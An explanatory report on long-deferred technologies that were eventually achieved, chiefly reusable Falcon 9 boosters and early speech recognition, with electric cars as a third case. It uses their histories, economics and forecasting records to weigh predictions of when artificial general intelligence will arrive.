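# Long-deferred goals that were eventually met: reusable rockets, speech recognition, electric cars, and what they suggest about AI

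## What does it mean for a long-deferred goal to be met?

A long-deferred goal is a technical aim that people pursue openly for decades while its expected date keeps getting later. People joke that such a technology is twenty years away and always will be. The usual example is fusion power, which is also the example in *678*, a page on the web comic wiki explain xkcd. Slate's *In Technology, Everything Is Always "Five to 10 Years Away"* (2017) has a shorter version of the joke in its title. The joke is no longer true of at least three goals. SpaceX lands and reuses the boosters of its orbital rockets, which are the first stages that lift the vehicle off the ground and separate before orbit. Phones and smart speakers recognise ordinary speech, and electric cars have reached the mass market.

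People expected all three goals to be met sooner than they were. In 1960 the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider expected significant speech recognition by 1965, according to Communications of the ACM. Energy Skeptic's *Who Killed the Electric Car & more importantly, the Electric Truck?* quotes a 1901 electrical journal as saying that demand for a proper car battery was so pressing that one must soon appear. The Saturday Evening Post's *Can the Electric Car Make a Comeback?* (2017) reprints a 1967 magazine article whose writer complained that he still could not buy an electric car that would take him to Providence and back. In the 1970s NASA promised that a reusable Space Shuttle would make spaceflight cheap, but flights remained expensive.

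Speech recognition has the best-documented record, because researchers in the field surveyed themselves. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports five surveys of attendees at a specialist workshop, held every six years from 1997. Each time, respondents predicted when the same twelve scenarios would happen, such as voice recognition being common at home. The median date was 13 years ahead in 1997, 17 in 2003 and 19 in 2009, so the predicted dates moved back by more than the six years between surveys. The 1997 attendees found their answers so gloomy that they agreed not to publish them, with funding agencies in mind. The median then fell to 10 years ahead in 2015 and 9 in 2021. Only 21 people answered the last survey, and one or two of the scenarios were partly jokes ("No more need for speech research"), so the exact figures deserve little weight.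 The change after 2009 is harder to dismiss, because the share of "never" answers also fell, from 28% to 2%.

### Three dates of arrival

How long each of these goals took to meet depends on which date counts as the end of the wait, and each has at least three candidates. One is the first demonstration, when the full function first works, whatever the scale or cost. Another is the first sale or operational use, when someone outside the laboratory uses the technology. A third is the start of routine use, when ordinary customers rely on it without special arrangements.

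| Goal | First demonstration | First sale or operational use | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing and reusing orbital boosters | 2015 (landing); 2017 (second flight) | 2017 | 2021 |
| Speech recognition | 1976 | 1996 | 2015–2021 |
| Electric cars | 1880s | 1890s; revived in 2008 | mid-2020s |

Most of these entries involve a judgement. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster after an orbital launch in December 2015. If the full function includes flying a booster again, the demonstration came only in March 2017, on a flight that was also the first operational use because it carried a paying customer's satellite. One could also argue for an earlier date, because in the 1990s McDonnell Douglas flew the DC-X, an experimental rocket that took off and landed vertically about half a dozen times, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting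 a Technology's Commercial Success*. But the DC-X demonstrated landing without launching anything towards orbit, which is the job that makes landing hard.

The speech entries depend on what counts as recognising speech. Bell Labs built a machine that recognised spoken digits in 1952, but the table starts with Harpy, a 1976 Carnegie Mellon system that handled connected sentences from a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Doctors and lawyers were buying dictation programs in the 1980s, though users often had to pause between words. The 1996 entry is IBM's MedSpeak, the first commercial product for continuous speech.

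Quartz dates the first practical electric cars to the 1880s and early 1890s and adds that they briefly outsold petrol cars in the United States around 1900. The Conversation's *The surprising history of how electric vehicles have played the long game* credits Robert Davidson, who built a 16-foot truck, with the first practical electric vehicle. The Saturday Evening Post calls the car that Tesla began selling in 2008 the first highway-legal, serial-production, all-electric car. That claim is hard to reconcile with the electric cars sold around 1900 and seems right only for the modern revival.

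Routine use is the vaguest of the three because it happens gradually. The entry for boosters is 2021 because in November of that year NASA, a customer, chose to send astronauts up on a booster that had already flown. The flight is listed in GameStar's *Eine Falcon-9-Rakete von SpaceX schafft alleine, wofür Europa rund fünf Jahre braucht* (2026). A stricter reader might choose April 2024, when Ars Technica's *SpaceX has now landed more boosters than most other rockets ever launch* (2024) described the launches as "extremely routine".

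In Language Log's *OK Google/Siri/Alexa/Cortana, What's Next?*, the linguist Mark Liberman recounts that while preparing a talk in 2015, he found it harder than he expected to produce plausible speech-recognition failures. Moore and Marxer read their 2021 survey as an acknowledgement that home voice recognition had become real (the median answer was 2022). Yet the same respondents did not expect accuracy equal to an average human transcriber until 2030, so a technology can be in daily use while specialists still consider the original problem open.

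The electric car was the last of the three technologies to become mainstream. The US Department of Energy's *The History of the Electric Car* (2014) reports that electric-drive vehicles, including hybrids, made up little more than 3% of new vehicle sales in 2014. Quartz describes the share in the mid-2020s as substantial and growing.

The length of the wait depends heavily on the starting date. From first demonstration to routine use, boosters took about 6 years, speech recognition 39 to 45, and electric cars roughly 140. From first operational use, boosters took about 4 years and speech recognition 19 to 25. Electric cars took about 130 years if the count starts in the 1890s, but some 17 if it starts with Tesla in 2008, which is less time than speech recognition took. The same three histories can therefore be used to argue either that technologies take forever or that they arrive quickly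 once they work.

### The test of arrival

In this report, a goal counts as met when ordinary customers rely on the technology and competitors have to match it. The first condition rules out demonstrations and products for enthusiasts. The second is needed because a government or a rich company can keep an uneconomic technology running for a long time. How competitors respond is a fairly good sign of whether the technology has changed the market.

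Reusable boosters count as a goal met, although SpaceX is its own biggest customer. Geekweek's *Falcon 9 ustanowił nowy rekord. Rakieta SpaceX poleciała 36 razy* (2026) credits the Falcon 9 with 165 launches in 2025 and 85% of American space missions. It also lists the outside customers of one booster, B1067, including NASA, several national satellite operators and the European Galileo navigation system. But when the hundredth Falcon 9 of 2026 flew, on 25 August, SpaceX had flown 77 missions that year for Starlink, its own satellite internet service, according to *Одна ракета — 37 запусков* (2026).

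The second condition is that rivals are under pressure to match the technology, which can be true for years before they manage it. Europe's Ariane 6 and Vega C still throw away their boosters, according to GameStar. United Launch Alliance, SpaceX's main American competitor, made 29 launches while the Falcon 9 booster B1067 alone made 35, according to tportal's *SpaceX-ov Falcon 9 ispisao novo poglavlje u povijesti svemirskih letova*.

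Speech recognition and electric cars more easily meet the test of attracting competitors. Apple launched its voice assistant Siri in 2011, and Microsoft and Amazon had competing assistants on the market by 2014. Mitsubishi, Nissan and General Motors followed Tesla into electric cars within a few years.

The test also helps to identify false starts, programmes or products that seemed to meet the goal but then ended or stayed marginal. General Motors leased its EV1 electric car to Californians from 1996 but never sold it, and later recalled the cars and crushed them. The Space Shuttle is a larger example. The orbiter Discovery flew 39 missions in 27 years, while the Falcon 9 booster B1067 made 36 flights in barely five years. Space Daily's *Falcon 9 booster B1067 was originally built around a goal* (2026) makes this comparison but cautions that the two vehicles did different jobs, since Discovery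 carried people all the way to orbit and back. NASA relied on the Shuttle, but commercial launch companies kept discarding their rockets throughout its career without losing their market as a result.

The electric cars of 1900 are an awkward case because the goal seems to have changed after they were built. People bought and relied on them, and makers of petrol cars responded by fitting an electric starter motor in place of the hand crank. Taken literally, the goal was met in 1900, before electric cars fell out of use. But once petrol cars had set the standard for range and price, people kept promising an electric car that could make the same trips for similar money, which the car of 1900 could not do.

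### Why the cases matter to arguments about AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, sets out eight definitions. Like this report, it separates several dates of arrival: first the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; then products and workflows incorporate it; then its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. The last stage goes somewhat beyond routine use as defined above.

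The choice of target matters at least as much for AGI as for cars. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, since framing affected the answers. AI also may not repeat the long delays between stages seen with earlier technologies. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

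Predicted dates for AGI have been missed too. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes this as an example of misprediction. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* and found that the most common was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Sceptics conclude that if AI is always predicted to be the same number of years away, forecasters have no real information about the date, and today's near dates deserve no more trust than Simon's. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) also describes a motive for the predictions, whose dates often follow funding cycles and competition between companies.

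Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts predicted no better than laymen, or at least no differently, is a popular part of this case, but it is wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and both men agreed with her. The DeepMind paper still repeated the finding almost nine years later. The predictions do cluster, but less strongly than first reported. In Armstrong's reanalysis, which Grace published, 36% of all the predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% for people working specifically on AGI and 27% for other AI researchers.

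The reply to the sceptics is that speech recognition and electric cars also missed their predicted dates for decades and then arrived. Quartz argues that people who dismissed new technologies usually judged the early version correctly, but wrongly assumed that later versions would have the same faults. It says that the same debates are now happening over AI. Speech recognition and electric cars disprove the claim that a goal with decades of missed dates is never met, but they are much weaker evidence that AGI will arrive soon. Quartz also drew its examples from technologies that had already succeeded, and three cases chosen because they succeeded cannot show how often such goals are met.

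These cases can suggest signposts, which are observable events or trends that make arrival within a stated period more likely. In Brooks's rough ranking, a technology that nobody has shown to work in a laboratory is a long way off, one that exists only as prototypes is still distant, and one already deployed at scale that needs only gradual refinement may be fairly close. Forecasters have to check any signpost against comparison goals, which are similar goals that are still unmet, such as fusion and the flying car. If the signpost appeared as often before disappointments there as it did before successes elsewhere, it doesn't help forecasters distinguish the two.

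The goals chosen for comparison also affect the reference class, the set of past cases judged similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. AGI gets a high starting probability if the class is electric cars and reusable rockets, and a low one if it is fusion and flying cars. Brooks would separate the two groups. He called the car and the rocket "fairly easy" because each built on decades of working machinery, and fusion very hard because it did not. But he wrote this in November 2018, almost three years after the first Falcon 9 booster landed.

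## How did landing and reusing orbital boosters become routine?

A booster is the largest part of an orbital rocket and usually the most expensive. LandSpace, a launch company in Beijing, says the booster accounts for about 70% of the cost of building its Zhuque-3 rocket, while fuel makes up only 1 to 3% of the cost of a launch, according to Global Times' *All 9 recovered engines from China's Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*. Even so, for more than half a century launch companies threw boosters away after a few minutes of use.

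In the 1960s, engineers were already planning to recover rockets after launch. Philip Bono of Douglas Aircraft designed a series of giant rockets that would return from orbit tail first and land on legs, using their own engines to slow down. The best known, ROMBUS, dates from 1964, but nobody built any of them. Part of the appeal of landing this way came from old science fiction, in which rockets did the same. The Space Review's *Taking the initiative* repeats a saying among engineers that it is how "God and Robert Heinlein would have wanted" it done. The Apollo lunar module used its engine to land on the Moon in 1969, but gravity there is weak and there was no air to heat the module or push it off course.

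### The Shuttle as partial reuse

In 1969 the Space Task Group, which advised President Nixon on what should follow Apollo, recommended that NASA concentrate on a reusable launch system. NASA's first studies favoured two reusable stages, with a piloted, winged booster that would carry the orbiter up and then fly back. That design was expected to have the lowest cost per flight, but it meant developing two difficult vehicles at once. In 1971 the White House budget office limited annual development spending to about half of what the design required, as the National Academies' *Selected Reusable Launch Vehicle Development History* recounts, so NASA gave up the reusable booster.

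The Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981, was only partly reusable. The orbiter, including its three main engines, glided back to a runway, and ships recovered the two solid-fuel boosters from the sea to be refurbished, but every flight needed a new external fuel tank. NASA needed the Pentagon's support, and the Pentagon wanted to launch a huge spy satellite and bring it back at short notice. Smithsonian Magazine's *Launch. Recover. Repeat* traces the orbiter's 30-ton payload and big wings to that demand.

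Preparing the orbiter to fly again took far more work than NASA had planned. More than 27,000 tiles protected it from the heat of re-entry, and after each flight technicians had to inspect every one and replace the damaged ones by hand. From the sixth mission on, they also removed all three main engines after every flight. This was quicker because testing the engines in place interfered with other work on the orbiter, and the engines blocked access to the compartment around them.

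The Space Shuttle cost far more to fly than promised. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why SpaceX's rocket landing is such a big deal* gives early estimates of as little as $9 million a flight and $118 per pound of cargo, against about $1.5 billion and $10,000 by the end. The two later figures are hard to reconcile, since $1.5 billion for a full 30-ton load comes to more than $20,000 a pound, but they exceed the early estimates by factors of about 167 per flight and 85 per pound. In 1975 *Flight International* reported that reusable craft would replace most of America's throwaway rockets within a decade, but throwaway rockets were still in use after the Shuttle retired in 2011.

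People disagree about why the Shuttle missed its cost goals. Smithsonian Magazine's writer blames politics and thinks a few organisations, including NASA, could have made a reusable launcher work. The National Academies committee doubted that even a fully funded two-stage Shuttle would have met the original goals, partly because NASA had assumed an unrealistic number of launches. Both accounts leave room for a cheaper kind of reuse, because the Shuttle's designers had taken on the hardest part of the problem, which was bringing an orbiter back from orbital speed with people on board. The committee was reviewing plans for an uncrewed booster that would reach only three to seven times the speed of sound, which it expected to need much less heat protection. A Falcon 9 booster separates at very roughly a quarter of orbital speed, so each kilogram of it has about a sixteenth as much energy to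 lose on the way down as a kilogram of an orbiter. The Shuttle's record was therefore weaker evidence against reusable boosters than many people thought.

### From the DC-X to Grasshopper

Vertical landing returned in the early 1990s with the DC-X, which McDonnell Douglas built for the Pentagon's missile-defence office. The Space Review puts its development cost at $60 million and says that it flew twice in one day with a minimal ground crew. The team saved money by using four RL-10 engines, a model with a long flight history. Smithsonian Magazine's *Reusable Launch Vehicles and Lunar Return* says that the engines could throttle down to 30% of full thrust. It also says that the vehicle was a one-third-scale version of a planned orbital craft and flew eight times. NASA then took over the programme. In 1996 a landing leg failed to extend because of a ground crew's mistake, and the DC-X fell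 over and burned. The flights ended because there was no other DC-X.

NASA had by then chosen a different design, the X-33, a single-stage vehicle meant to land on a runway, which it cancelled in 2001. In 1998 it also asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to study an option closer to what eventually worked, liquid-fuelled boosters that would replace the Shuttle's solid ones and fly back to a runway. One resulting proposal said the vehicle required "no technology breakthroughs", but NASA kept the solid boosters. A 2011 article in The Space Review argued that the two companies had no real incentive to pursue the idea for their own rockets either. They had a guaranteed customer in the US government, and they had removed most of the competition by merging their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA).

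Even in 2012, a National Academies committee did not believe that a business case could yet be made for a reusable booster, though it thought one was technically achievable in a well-run programme.

SpaceX first tried to recover its boosters with parachutes, but on the first two Falcon 9 flights, in 2010, the boosters broke up as they fell back into the atmosphere, before the parachutes could open. The company then switched to landing on engine power and built Grasshopper, a Falcon 9 first-stage tank with one engine and fixed steel legs. Grasshopper made eight flights at McGregor, Texas, between September 2012 and October 2013, starting with a hop of about two metres and finishing at 744 metres. A successor with three engines reached 1,000 metres in 2014, but that August a faulty sensor sent it off course and its safety system blew it up.

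Grasshopper did little that the DC-X had not done twenty years earlier. The important difference was that SpaceX also had an orbital rocket in regular service, on which it could test the rest of the return.

### How a booster returns

Hops test only the last part of the descent. During a real launch, the booster separates about 50 miles up while moving sideways at several times the speed of sound. A Falcon 9 booster returns in five steps.

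1. Small thrusters fire nitrogen gas to turn the booster around, so that its engines point in the direction of travel.
2. If there is enough propellant, three of the nine engines restart and push the booster back towards the launch site. On heavier missions it skips this burn and continues along its arc to a drone ship, an uncrewed landing barge that waits several hundred kilometres out at sea.
3. As the booster meets thicker air, three engines fire again. This entry burn slows the vehicle before heat and air pressure can destroy it.
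4. Four lattice-shaped grid fins near the top of the booster tilt to steer it through the air towards the landing point.
5. In the last half-minute or so one engine, sometimes three, restarts for the landing burn, and four legs fold out just before touchdown.

The final landing burn has to bring the booster's speed to zero at exactly the height of the deck. A nearly empty booster is so light that even one engine at its lowest throttle pushes up with more force than the booster weighs, so it cannot hover while the computer corrects its position. If the burn starts too early, the booster stops in mid-air and begins to climb again. If it starts too late, the booster hits the deck too fast.

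A Falcon 9 booster can launch and land in less than nine minutes. *SpaceX launches Starlink satellites from California as Falcon 9 cadence slows* (Dinner, 2026) gives the times for a flight on 23 October 2026. The booster separated about two and a half minutes after lift-off, started its landing burn just after eight minutes and landed on the drone ship some 20 seconds later.

The entry burn was the least familiar step, because the engines have to start while the rocket is flying backwards at supersonic speed. NASA wanted to use the same technique to land on Mars, so in September 2014 it filmed one of SpaceX's descents with infrared cameras.

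### Practice on paid flights

SpaceX learned to do all this on launches that customers had already paid for. The main attempts went as follows.

| Date | Landing place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Open ocean | The entry burn worked, but the booster began to spin, which starved the landing engine of fuel |
| April 2014 | Open ocean | The booster reached the surface upright and almost at rest; rough seas destroyed it |
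| January 2015 | Drone ship | The grid fins ran out of hydraulic fluid and the booster struck the deck |
| April 2015 | Drone ship | A throttle valve responded too slowly; the booster touched down and tipped over |
| December 2015 | Cape Canaveral | First successful landing after an orbital launch |
| January 2016 | Drone ship | The booster landed, but one leg did not lock and it fell over |
| April 2016 | Drone ship | First successful landing at sea |
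| March 2017 | Drone ship | The booster from April 2016 flew again and landed again |

By the time a booster starts its descent, the customer no longer needs it. Every other launch company would have lost the stage anyway, so the only added expenses of a crash for SpaceX were the legs and fins, some propellant and repairs to the landing ship. Engineers could then fix the problem on the next booster, which was already on the production line. The DC-X team had one vehicle and no revenue from flying it, so a single bad landing ended the programme.

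The landing tests required a rocket with performance to spare, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said after the 2017 reflight that the company had spent at least $1 billion developing reuse. Because SpaceX ran the tests during launches for paying customers, they also stopped when those launches did. After a Falcon 9 broke up on its way to orbit in June 2015, for reasons unrelated to landing, SpaceX could not try another landing until December.

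Outsiders could see progress before the first successful landing. In April 2014 a booster reached the sea upright and almost at rest, and in January 2015 another reached the drone ship, a far smaller target, but hit the deck too hard. *Launch. Recover. Repeat*, a Smithsonian Magazine article from early 2015, said that enough had already worked to make a landing likely. This was a good forecast, made from public evidence months before the first success. In 2012, when the only evidence was small hops, an outsider would have had much less reason for confidence.

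SpaceX landed its booster on 21 December 2015 after a launch that put 11 communications satellites into orbit. A month earlier, Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin had landed the booster of its New Shepard rocket, but New Shepard only goes up to the edge of space and back, so its booster has little sideways speed to lose. Commentators credited SpaceX with the engineering but had fair doubts about the economics, which a landing could not resolve. Jonathan Coopersmith, a historian of technology at Texas A&M University, told the Christian Science Monitor that it was still unclear how far the landing would move "the economic needle". Smithsonian Magazine, in the article on lunar return, raised concerns about the reliability of used boosters and the time and cost of refurbishing them.

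### When does reuse pay?

A reused booster saves the cost of building a new one, but it adds costs of its own. SpaceX has to recover and refurbish it, and the rocket carries less payload, because legs, fins and the propellant for the return all take up weight. Let B be the cost of a booster, U the cost of everything else in a launch, and P the payload the rocket can carry when it throws the booster away. The cost per unit of payload is then

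(B + U) / P

for a rocket that throws its booster away. If the booster flies n times, refurbishment costs R per flight and the rocket loses a fraction k of its payload, the cost becomes

(B/n + R + U) / (P(1 − k)).

Setting the two equal gives the number of flights at which reuse breaks even:

n = B / (B − R − k(B + U)).

Reusing a booster saves money only if the cost of refurbishment plus the value of the payload capacity lost to reuse is less than the price of a new booster. Otherwise, no number of flights will make reuse pay.

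Suppose a booster costs $30 million and the rest of the launch costs $20 million. These numbers are illustrative, but the split is realistic, since Musk said in 2018 that the booster made up about 60% of the cost of a launch. If the booster is thrown away, launching a full payload costs $50 million. The table compares a favourable case for reuse with an unfavourable one.

| Flights per booster | Cost with R = 3, k = 0.3 | Cost with R = 10, k = 0.4 |
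|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 54.3 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 47.1 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 41.4 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 37.1 | 55.0 |
| 37 | 34.0 | 51.4 |

Reuse pays from the third flight in the favourable case, but in the unfavourable case the cost approaches 50 and never falls below it. The formula slightly overstates the cost of reuse by charging for refurbishment on the first flight, but removing that charge changes neither result. Two engineers could therefore agree on the price of a booster and still disagree about whether reuse pays, if only one of them expected Shuttle-like work between flights.

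After about ten flights, reusing a booster saves little more. In the favourable case, ten flights bring the cost down to 37.1, and another 27 lower it by only about 3 more. By then the booster contributes little to the cost, most of which comes from the rest of the rocket. SpaceX has reduced that part too by recovering the fairing, the two-piece shell that protects the satellites. *Он защищает Starlink и стоит $6 млн* (2026) cites Musk's 2017 figure of about $6 million for a fairing and reports that one fairing half has flown 40 times.

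The formula also understates the benefit of reuse for many customers. It assumes that every launch is full, but a satellite that weighs half of what the rocket can lift can still fly if the limit drops by 30%. For such a customer, only the cost per launch matters, and reuse pays off from the second flight in both cases. The payload penalty matters mainly for very heavy satellites and for large constellations, where each launch carries as many satellites as the rocket can lift.

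### What ULA and Arianespace argued

SpaceX's competitors made roughly this calculation with less favourable numbers. In 2020 Tory Bruno, then ULA's chief executive, said that landing boosters on their engines would break even only if the fleet averaged around ten flights per booster. With the booster and launch costs used above, a payload loss of 40% and refurbishment at 7 per flight give exactly ten, so his estimate did not need extreme assumptions. Averaging ten flights across a fleet is also harder than flying one booster ten times, because a booster lost on its second flight lowers the average.

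Musk answered later that year that the payload loss was below 40% and that recovery and refurbishment cost less than 10%, so SpaceX was about even after two flights and ahead after three. Those limits do not quite support his conclusion, because at a 40% loss even free refurbishment would only break even at the third flight. But SpaceX's published capacities for high orbits were 8.3 tonnes without recovery and 5.5 tonnes with it, a loss of about 34%. If refurbishment cost a tenth as much as a new booster, SpaceX would break even at about three flights. Most public figures for refurbishment come from SpaceX, so outsiders could verify the payload loss more easily than the refurbishment cost.

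ULA planned to recover only the engines, the most expensive part of the first stage. Its Vulcan rocket would drop them after use, and an aircraft would catch them in mid-air. This would have kept the payload loss small, because the rocket would not need to save propellant for a landing. Airbus, which was then developing Ariane 6 with a partner, had a similar idea called Adeline. By 2025, the engines and electronics would fly home as a winged drone. The Christian Science Monitor reported both plans in 2015, when ULA hoped to fly Vulcan in 2019. Vulcan first flew in January 2024, without engine recovery, and Ariane 6 still discards its boosters.

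Arianespace, the company that sells Ariane launches, was dismissive of reuse at first. Richard Bowles, who ran its Singapore office, told an industry conference in 2013 that SpaceX was selling a dream. The more serious European objection was that reuse would leave factory workers idle. Alain Charmeau, head of ArianeGroup, which builds the rockets and owns most of Arianespace, told the German magazine Der Spiegel in 2018 that Europe could count on perhaps ten launches a year. If each rocket could fly ten times, he said, his workers would build one and then have nothing to do until the following year.

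This is a sound point about costs, though it may also sound like a defence of jobs. Suppose that 20 of the booster's cost of 30 is its share of a factory that costs 200 a year to run and builds ten boosters. If the company builds only one booster a year, that booster costs 210, because it carries the factory's full 200. Spread over ten flights, it adds 21 to each launch instead of 3. With the favourable values for refurbishment and payload loss, the cost per full payload becomes about 63, which is higher than if the company threw away a new booster on each of the ten flights. At a hundred launches a year, the factory would again build ten boosters, and the cost would fall back to 37. The development cost per launch also depends on the number of flights. Musk's billion dollars would add $50 million to each launch over 20 flights, but less than $2 million over 600.

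So the objections were mostly correct for a company with ten launches a year, and the disagreement was about how many launches there would be. Other companies' satellites would not have filled SpaceX's schedule, and SpaceX created most of the extra demand itself with Starlink, which accounts for about three-quarters of Falcon 9 flights in 2026, by Dinner's count. Coopersmith had asked how low the price could go and how many customers would come at that price. The advertised price of a Falcon 9 launch rose from $62 million in 2016 to $67 million in 2022, though by less than inflation. SpaceX seems to have kept most of the savings and spent them on launching its own satellites. A forecaster who had studied only the existing launch market would have had good reason to agree with Charmeau.

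### The position in late 2026

SpaceX had landed boosters 532 times by 13 November 2025 (Wicho, 2025, *Blue Origin consigue recuperar la primera etapa de su cohete New Glenn*). By August 2026, the Falcon 9 total was more than 600 (Wall, 2026, *Touchdown! Private Chinese rocket aces landing on 2nd-ever flight*). The Falcon 9 flew 118 times in 2026 through the end of October (Wall, 2026, *Happy Halloween! SpaceX launches 27 Starlink satellites to orbit from California*). If nearly all of those boosters landed, the total by then was around 650 or a little higher.

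The most-flown booster, B1067, completed its 37th flight on 25 August 2026, carrying 29 Starlink satellites (AIAA, *SpaceX Falcon 9 Booster Sets Reuse Record With 37th Flight*, 2026). According to Space Daily, SpaceX had designed this version of the booster to fly at least ten times without major refurbishment. The record still stood in early November, when SpaceX put B1067 on display at Kennedy Space Center (*Флагман флота SpaceX*, 2026). Another booster, B1063, had reached 36 flights. The time between flights is perhaps better evidence about refurbishment than the record. Ars Technica's *A Falcon 9 booster turns 5 years old* (2026) reports that B1067 sometimes flew twice in one month, which would be impossible if engineers had to take it apart as NASA's did with the Shuttle's engines.

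One day at the start of October 2026 shows who now relies on these boosters. SpaceX launched three rockets in less than 13 hours. They carried a crew of four to the International Space Station for NASA, 130 payloads for commercial and scientific customers, and a classified satellite for American intelligence. Four boosters came back, the most SpaceX had ever recovered in one day, as OKdiario's *SpaceX recupera cuatro propulsores en un mismo día por primera vez* reports. (One of the three rockets was a Falcon Heavy, which has more than one booster.)

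Other companies took about ten years to repeat the landing of December 2015. Blue Origin succeeded on 13 November 2025, on the second flight of its large New Glenn rocket. It flew and landed the same booster again on 19 April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Blue Origin marks first landing of reused New Glenn rocket booster*. On 28 May a New Glenn exploded during an engine test, wrecking the company's only launch pad for the rocket. Blue Origin later blamed a faulty oxygen valve, FOX 35 Orlando's *Blue Origin rebuilds tower at Cape Canaveral Space Force Base* (2026) reports. In early November Blue Origin moved the next launch to January 2027, according to Reuters sources cited in CNA's *Blue Origin delays New Glenn rocket launch into January, sources say* (2026).

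Chinese teams failed twice to recover an orbital booster before they succeeded. In December 2025, LandSpace's Zhuque-3 and the state-built Long March 12A both reached orbit on their first flights but lost their boosters (Wicho, *Fallan los intentos de recuperación de las primeras etapas de los cohetes*, 2025). On 10 July 2026, the first Long March 10B, from the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, brought its booster down over a platform at sea, where hooks on the booster caught a net. This was the first time anyone had recovered a booster on a rocket's maiden flight (Billings, *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone*, 2026). The hooks weigh less than landing legs, so the rocket should lose less payload capacity. The platform was more than 300 kilometres from the launch site (Global Times, *China enters rocket recovery era as experts highlight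 breakthroughs*, 2026). The corporation said it planned to fly the booster again before the end of the year.

Zhuque-3 landed on legs on 18 August 2026 (19 August in China), on its second flight. LandSpace then removed all nine engines, shipped them to its engine plant and fired them again. On 20 November it announced that all nine had passed, though it had not yet reflown a recovered booster. Its engineers replaced or tightened some fasteners, and one of the managers told Global Times that the hardest decision was which parts to open and which to leave alone. The manager expects flight data to make much of that work unnecessary, which would lower R.

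The Falcon 9 is probably past its peak. Dinner expects just under 150 flights for 2026, down from 165 in 2025. Wall (2026) reported in *A vision of the future* that SpaceX launched no Starlink satellites on it in November, the first calendar month without a Starlink launch since November 2022. The newest Starlink satellites are too large for the Falcon 9, and SpaceX is developing a bigger rocket, Starship, whose upper stage is also meant to land and fly again. Starship is still in test flights. Once it enters service, SpaceX plans to retire the Falcon 9 almost entirely.

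## How did speech recognition become good enough to use?

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, called its 1952 digit recogniser Audrey, short for Automatic Digit Recognizer. Reports of its accuracy differ. *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (Spicer, 2021), a history for the Computer History Museum, gives 90%, and only for the voice of Audrey's inventor. The engineers' own paper, *Automatic Recognition of Spoken Digits* (Davis, Biddulph and Balashek, 1952), reported 97 to 99% for a single speaker and said the circuit could be adjusted to suit another. Without that adjustment Audrey did worse, and *Ears for Computers* (Scientific American, 1955) mentioned its trouble with people other than one of its designers.

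Even a machine that recognizes 97% of digits correctly gets a seven-digit telephone number right only about 80% of the time, according to *Speech Recognition*, a set of IEEE lecture slides on the history of the field. At 90% per digit, the figure would be 48%. Audrey also needed a six-foot rack of vacuum tubes to enter digits that callers could already dial by hand.

Fifteen years later the machines were smaller but not much more capable. IBM's Shoebox of 1961 recognised 16 words. Another IBM device, which Science News described as promising in 1967, recognised the words "one" to "nine".

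### Pierce's letter and McCarthy's reply

John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs, thought speech recognition research was making no progress. He had named the transistor and supervised the team that developed it, so research funders listened to him. In 1966 a committee he chaired persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he criticized speech recognition research in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". Mark Liberman quotes the main passages in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the IBM researcher who did most to answer Pierce.

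Pierce first complained that speech recognition attracted money through glamour, much as schemes for extracting gold from the sea did, whereas nobody gets careless funding by offering to make soap 10% cheaper. He wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He thought the researchers had fooled themselves as well as their sponsors, and said most of them behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". A typical researcher became convinced that he could solve the whole problem, then built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons. Pierce called this work "an experience, not an experiment" because the researcher learned nothing definite from it.

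Pierce also doubted that general speech recognition was possible. He thought people rely on a general sense of what a conversation is about and guess the rest, rather than identifying each sound or even each word. Sadaoki Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, recalls Pierce's example of a noisy train, on which native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a "general phonetic typewriter", which would type whatever anyone said, was "simply impossible" unless it had an intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. For more limited systems, he put the best accuracy so far at about 95%, with small vocabularies and a few speakers, and saw no economically sound application.

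By the end of November 1969, John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had a draft reply in his computer files at Stanford that he had presumably written himself. He agreed that speakers leave out much of the sound their words nominally contain, and that transcribing speech into standard English often requires understanding it. But he argued that nobody yet knew how much English a machine could transcribe from sound and grammar alone, and that a rough phonetic transcript might be useful even if it was not proper English. He also argued that a computer taking spoken commands can know which ones make sense at that moment, so it can use expectations much as a person does.

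A PDP-10, a large research computer of the time, could recognise a 100-word vocabulary in real time with 95% accuracy, which McCarthy said was not good enough. He thought speech might become economically useful for limited purposes, such as giving commands to a shared computer, given computers ten times as powerful, a display showing what the machine had recognised, and a few more years of improvement in the programs.

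McCarthy's forecast about limited uses held up well. Threshold Technology of New Jersey had sold over 500 speech recognition systems by 1979, according to the newspaper report *Computers learn to talk*. Most were for quality control or sorting, where workers had their hands full and could call out "pass" or "fail". He had imagined different customers, but the systems used small vocabularies in restricted situations, as he had predicted.

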